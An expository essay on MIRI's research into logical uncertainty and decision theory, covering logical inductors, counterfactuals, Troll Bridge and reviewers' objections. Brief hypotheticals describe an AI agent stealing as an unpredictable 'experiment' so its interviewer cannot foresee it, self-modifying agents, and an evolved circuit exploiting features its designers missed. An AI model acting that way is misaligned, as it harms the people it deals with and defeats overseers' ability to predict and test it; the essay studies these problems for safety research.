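If the price of a sentence kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. Every price must therefore converge. Similar trades show that the limiting prices are coherent. Demski's approximations already had a coherent limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of their method is how early its probabilities become reasonable.

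A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though PA cannot prove this as a general law. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and PA can prove it for any particular n by running the program. Even if that run takes far more than n days, a logical inductor learns to give the nth sentence a probability near 1 by day n. Otherwise, a patient trader like the one in the 60-cent example could exploit it. The inductor also learns to make the probabilities of the three outputs add up to about 1 before it can tell which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next formula without a proof after enough of the earlier ones had turned out true.

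Prices in the same market also come to match frequencies. Suppose the nth sentence is that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate the digit in time. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying, and about one share in ten would pay $1, an average gain of 2 cents a share. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 10 cents as n grows. This assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out a subseries in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, which seems likely for pi but remains unproved.

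Logical inductors are also non-dogmatic in the limit. Suppose that the axioms do not refute φ but its price falls towards zero. A trader can spend 50 cents on one share when the price reaches 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reaches 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Yet on every day φ is true in some plausible world, where each of the trader's shares is worth $1, and the number of shares keeps growing. The limiting price must therefore be above zero. A similar argument with selling shows that the price of a sentence with no proof cannot approach $1.

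Since the market is itself a program, a logical inductor over PA can assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, and it learns to do so accurately. It can also handle paradoxical claims, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. As n grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. This depends on the requirement that traders' orders vary continuously with price. A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at 80 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price.

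A logical inductor also learns to trust its later probabilities. Its present probability for a sentence approaches the average probability it expects to assign on a chosen later day, so it does not expect that probability to rise or fall on average. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it now gives φ a probability of at least 95%, even if φ seems unlikely without that assumption. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. If φ states that its own later probability will be below 50%, then a later probability of 50% or more would make φ false.

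### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed their method to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. These ten results are their main evidence that the criterion captures something important about good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports the ordinary laws of probability.

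The Gaifman condition is not among the twelve, and no improvement to the algorithm could add it, because no program can approximate a coherent prior over PA that meets it. For example, the probability that a logical inductor over PA assigns to PA's consistency converges to a number below 1, because the deductive process never rules out worlds in which a nonstandard number encodes a contradiction. The inductor does better when proof length is limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, it assigns probability close to 1 on day n, once n is large enough, to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. Leaving the nonstandard worlds open is also useful, because conditioning on a new axiom consistent with PA then produces a logical inductor for the larger theory.

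A more practical worry is that the criterion rules out only errors that go on forever, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23, or on any finite number of days, were replaced with zero. A mathematician therefore cannot use the criterion to work out how much more likely the twin prime conjecture became on the day Zhang proved his bound.

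There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ while checking its price against smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so the price eventually fails a check. This procedure would decide what PA can prove, which no program can do.

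The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it simulates an ever-growing collection of traders and finds its prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They suggest that a market with a limited set of simple traders might handle logical uncertainty well in a narrow field, but leave this to be tested by experiment. The polynomial-time limit on traders is not essential either. A market that only had to withstand faster, simpler traders would need less computation but would learn fewer patterns.

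It is less clear whether resistance to exploitation is the right requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning". In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, they concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". When the reasoner with four possible combinations of A and B proved that A implies B, she could see from the row she deleted why each probability changed. A logical inductor finds its new prices by searching for a fixed point, and we can't explain each change by looking at that search. This is a loss for anyone who hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would describe how a particular proof should change a particular belief.

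Logical induction also leaves open how a reasoner should use her probabilities. Someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture cannot tell a logical inductor to concentrate on it, because the algorithm has no mechanism for prioritizing particular questions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later developed a related theory of choice, in which an agent facing an endless series of decisions keeps testing efficiently computable hypotheses and follows those whose predicted rewards it actually receives.

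Questions about impossible situations are harder to assess. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Once the theorem is proved, any conclusion follows logically from its falsehood. Until the deductive process reaches that proof, a logical inductor can give some probability to worlds in which the theorem fails, and its beliefs about those worlds may well be sensible. But the probability of those worlds goes to 0 in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem guaranteeing that the inductor's answers about them are reasonable.

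## Logical counterfactuals and the case for the research agenda

MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty came from an argument about AI safety that Soares and Fallenstein set out in their agenda. They start from the claim that a very capable AI system would do almost all of its reasoning under logical uncertainty. It would have to judge where a plan leads or what a piece of software will do, usually without time to work out the full answer.

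Soares and Fallenstein worried most about a system that rewrites itself or builds a successor. If the system could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter. So the system has to decide whether to trust a program whose behaviour it cannot compute, and if it misjudges, every later version inherits the mistake.

They also claim that passing tests is not enough reason to trust such reasoning. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program to try to evolve an electronic circuit that worked as an oscillator. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution in a simulation of only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a precise statement of the problem that a system's reasoning should solve, so that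 people can ask why a particular program solves it.

Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for reasoning in general what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what a practical program approximates.

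Soares and Fallenstein argue that ordinary AI research might not produce this understanding in time, because engineers can build powerful systems using methods that work for reasons nobody understands. They also argue that people cannot safely leave the problem to AI systems. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for faster approximations to Bayes' theorem and check the results, but without the theory they can only ask for good ways to revise beliefs and cannot tell whether the answer is right.

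The last step in the argument is the choice to begin with sentences of logic. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) writes that he did not expect advanced AI to be built from logic. He explains that logic is the main tool mathematics has for expressing claims like "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would have switched to a better one. Starting with logic assumes that lessons about sentences will carry over to other kinds of reasoning, which is easier to doubt than the rest of the argument.

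### Playing against an exact copy

Decision-making is the most demanding use of the theory. Soares describes the whole problem of AI as finding an input that makes the output of a certain function large. The input is the system's next action, and the output is how good the world will be if the system takes it. The system needs a theory of logical uncertainty to search for good inputs, because it cannot compute the function exactly. It also needs a decision theory to identify the right function by defining what "if the system takes it" means.

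The phrase is hard to define for a deterministic program, which will take only one of the available actions. To compare that action with the others, the program must evaluate claims about what would follow if it gave a different output. Such claims are logical counterfactuals, which philosophers call counterpossibles.

Some counterpossibles seem easy to assess. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein mention the claim that internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP. Roughly, P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim would still sound sensible after someone had proved that P and NP differ. In formal logic, however, a falsehood implies everything, so the claim that encryption would become stronger would then be equally true.

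Soares and Fallenstein's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. The table shows what one of them, the agent, receives.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, evaluates an action by changing it and holding fixed everything that the action does not physically affect. The agent's choice has no physical effect on the copy, so the theory gives the copy some fixed probability p of cooperating. The agent then expects

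- 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p from cooperating, and
- 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting.

Defecting has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever p is. The agent therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each receives 1. If their shared program had cooperated, each would have received 2. The payoffs of 3 and 0, which make defection look attractive, can occur only if two identical programs give different outputs.

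Many philosophers, including David Lewis, accept the calculation and hold that defection is rational, since the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the two choices are logically connected even though neither causes the other. They say the agent should imagine changing the algorithm's output everywhere it runs, which leaves only payoffs of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. This idea is part of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

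The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the opponent matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An AI system could face similar odds with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict it. It is much harder to say in general which other programs would change along with the agent's, and Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for doing so. An opponent might, for example, run the same algorithm in another programming language, or base its choice on a rough model of the agent.

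The dilemma also supports their claim that AI systems cannot be left to fix their own reasoning. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself. Before it is copied, the agent sees that a rewritten version would cooperate with its copy and earn 2 instead of 1, so it rewrites itself. If it can first rewrite itself only after being copied, it treats the copy's decision as independent of its own and sees no benefit in the change, even though its goals are the same. This is a counterexample to the claim that a clever enough agent will always correct a bad decision rule, although real systems do not follow causal decision theory exactly.

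### Why uncertainty about the output is not enough

An agent that has not finished deliberating can have ordinary uncertainty about its own output. Suppose it assigns probability one half to "my program cooperates" and is sure that the copy will match it. It expects a payoff of 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, so it cooperates. In this case, it needs only logical uncertainty and the usual rule for conditional probability.

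Soares appealed to this case when a reviewer suggested that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty but not the other way round. He replied that the agent must assign probabilities to both outputs, although at least one of them is impossible. This shows why counterfactual reasoning needs a theory of logical uncertainty, but it does not show that such a theory would be sufficient.

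One difficulty arises when the agent can predict its own choice. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it will not do A. Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) why adding a little uncertainty does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so it should expect other things to go wrong too. This conditional probability is correct, but it is a poor reason for the agent to go left.

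Using proofs instead of probabilities does not help either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some action leads to each. In the copy dilemma, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. But suppose the algorithm is used to find which of High, Med and Low would be best for a program that always outputs Low, where High leads to the best outcome. It may return Med, because Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs Med, which makes "if it outputs Med, the best outcome follows" a theorem.

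The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choices, provided that it can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real program can do. Demski and Garrabrant show what may happen to an agent that can only search for a limited time. The agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and keeps the one it takes. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

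Let S be the sentence "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". The agent ends up with $5 for the following reasons:

1. If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5.
2. S would then be true. The agent would indeed get $5, and the part about the $10 would hold because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic.
3. The agent's formal system can prove that a proof of S would make S true.
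4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So S has a proof, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the $5.

More thinking does not help, because the agent has made no logical error. S is true, but it does not describe what the agent would receive if it took the $10.

### Decisions with a logical inductor

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, finds that agents using logical inductors need not learn to take the $10, even though logical inductors learn from experience. He considers a series of agents that face this choice. The nth agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected reward conditional on each action, and takes the $5 only if that action has the higher estimate.

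The trouble comes from bets that apply only if a certain action occurs. Suppose a wealthy trader keeps betting that the $10 will turn out to be worth nothing, on condition that the agent takes it. These bets keep the expected reward for the $10 low, so the agent takes the $5 and the bet is cancelled. The trader loses no money and traders who bet the other way gain none, so the same thing happens the next day. The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor, because nobody can make money by correcting a belief that is never tested.

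An obvious repair is forced exploration, which makes the agent test such beliefs. When the agent becomes too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one. It then sometimes takes the $10, and the trader loses money. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

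But an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from exploration. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare, unpredictable experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing appears beneficial. An agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job. The copy dilemma has the same problem if the two programs explore at different times. An agent that defects as an experiment while its copy cooperates receives 3, which it could never get by deciding to defect.

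Benson-Tilsen proposed another repair in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. Each agent in a series computes what earlier agents did and what various traders had predicted, and learns from both how to achieve its goal.

Demski later defended using conditional probabilities in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, arguing that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted should equal its expectations conditional on acting, because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets that it is sure to lose. But he also calls the Troll Bridge problem "real and concerning" for agents that reason this way.

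In Troll Bridge, an agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying put. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to a loss. If it crossed anyway, its logic would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So a proof that crossing is bad would imply that crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad, so it stays put even though its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe. Demski thinks there are ways out, one of which keeps the two kinds of expectation equal but still treats them as distinct.

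Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns choices that an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned something. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate such choices with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. Always hiding the card costs her 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, she follows the plan she would have chosen before the draw.

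Now suppose a distant digit of pi decides which card she gets. She would have to choose her plan as if she had not calculated the digit. But a reasoner who has calculated very little may be too ignorant to choose a good plan. Garrabrant found no satisfactory way for a logical inductor to ignore the results of some computations while using others.

Garrabrant was also doubtful when Demski looked for a new foundation for decision theory in betting arguments like those behind logical induction. He thought logical induction succeeded because logical uncertainty is largely a matter of doing probability theory with limited resources. But he did not think an agent's reasoning about a world that contains it was expected utility theory with limited resources. The failures above support his view, since neither the copy dilemma nor the $5 and $10 problem becomes easier with a faster computer.

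### Objections to the agenda

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder considering a grant to MIRI, commissioned anonymous reviews of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, three for each paper. One paper is about formal systems that reason about their own proofs. The other two, "Inductive Coherence" and a paper on online learning with unbounded delays, concern logical uncertainty. All nine reviews predate the publication of logical induction.

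The reviewers of those two papers were mostly unimpressed. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results on online learning in a day or two. Another found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original question was how to reason without enough of it. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time and does not guarantee that an early estimate is any good.

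Soares conceded that neither paper was compelling on its own, but said the interesting part was how hard they were to combine. He regarded the slow algorithm as progress because earlier ideal methods, such as Solomonoff's, could not be computed at all.

One of the funder's advisers raised a more fundamental objection about safety. He or she argued that a system could miss many patterns and still be perfectly safe, as long as it was suitably unsure about what it had not proved, and that a system with the properties MIRI wanted might be dangerously overconfident at any particular moment. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Logical induction is open to the same complaint, since it guarantees nothing about a given day. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected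 other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

He traced the remaining disagreement to two judgements. He thought it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human system safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and he thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He and the reviewers agreed that, by default, people would not understand those principles when such systems arrived. A reviewer of the paper on formal proofs thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and learn from experience how reliable they were.

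By 2026, AI systems write software and solve famous open problems in mathematics, and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis together with one of them. Their developers trained them to reason without first defining good reasoning under logical uncertainty, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for this. They wrote that poorly understood methods might be enough to produce superintelligence, and that the result would be dangerous because people would then find it very hard to align such a system with human interests. The successes in mathematics do count against Soares's hope of changing which kind of AI came first.

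They are weaker evidence about whether the theory is needed for safety. Mathematicians can accept Alpöge and Claude's proof without trusting either, because Lean's proof checker has confirmed it. No comparable program can check whether a plan is wise or whether a successor will behave well. Similarly, AI mathematicians might prove theorems about a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals, but a proof checker cannot determine whether the definition is right.

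Soares and Fallenstein considered what to do if the problem proved too hard to solve in time. One option was to ask an AI system to work out which decision theory people would choose if they had longer to think. They warned that people would first have to trust the system's reasoning enough to give it that task.

In 2024 MIRI began to prioritize public communication and policy over technical research. In September 2025 Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Work on logical uncertainty continues, including the 2026 results of Mercier and colleagues on coherent priors, but those results concern which probabilities a reasoner can have and leave the problem of logical counterfactuals open.
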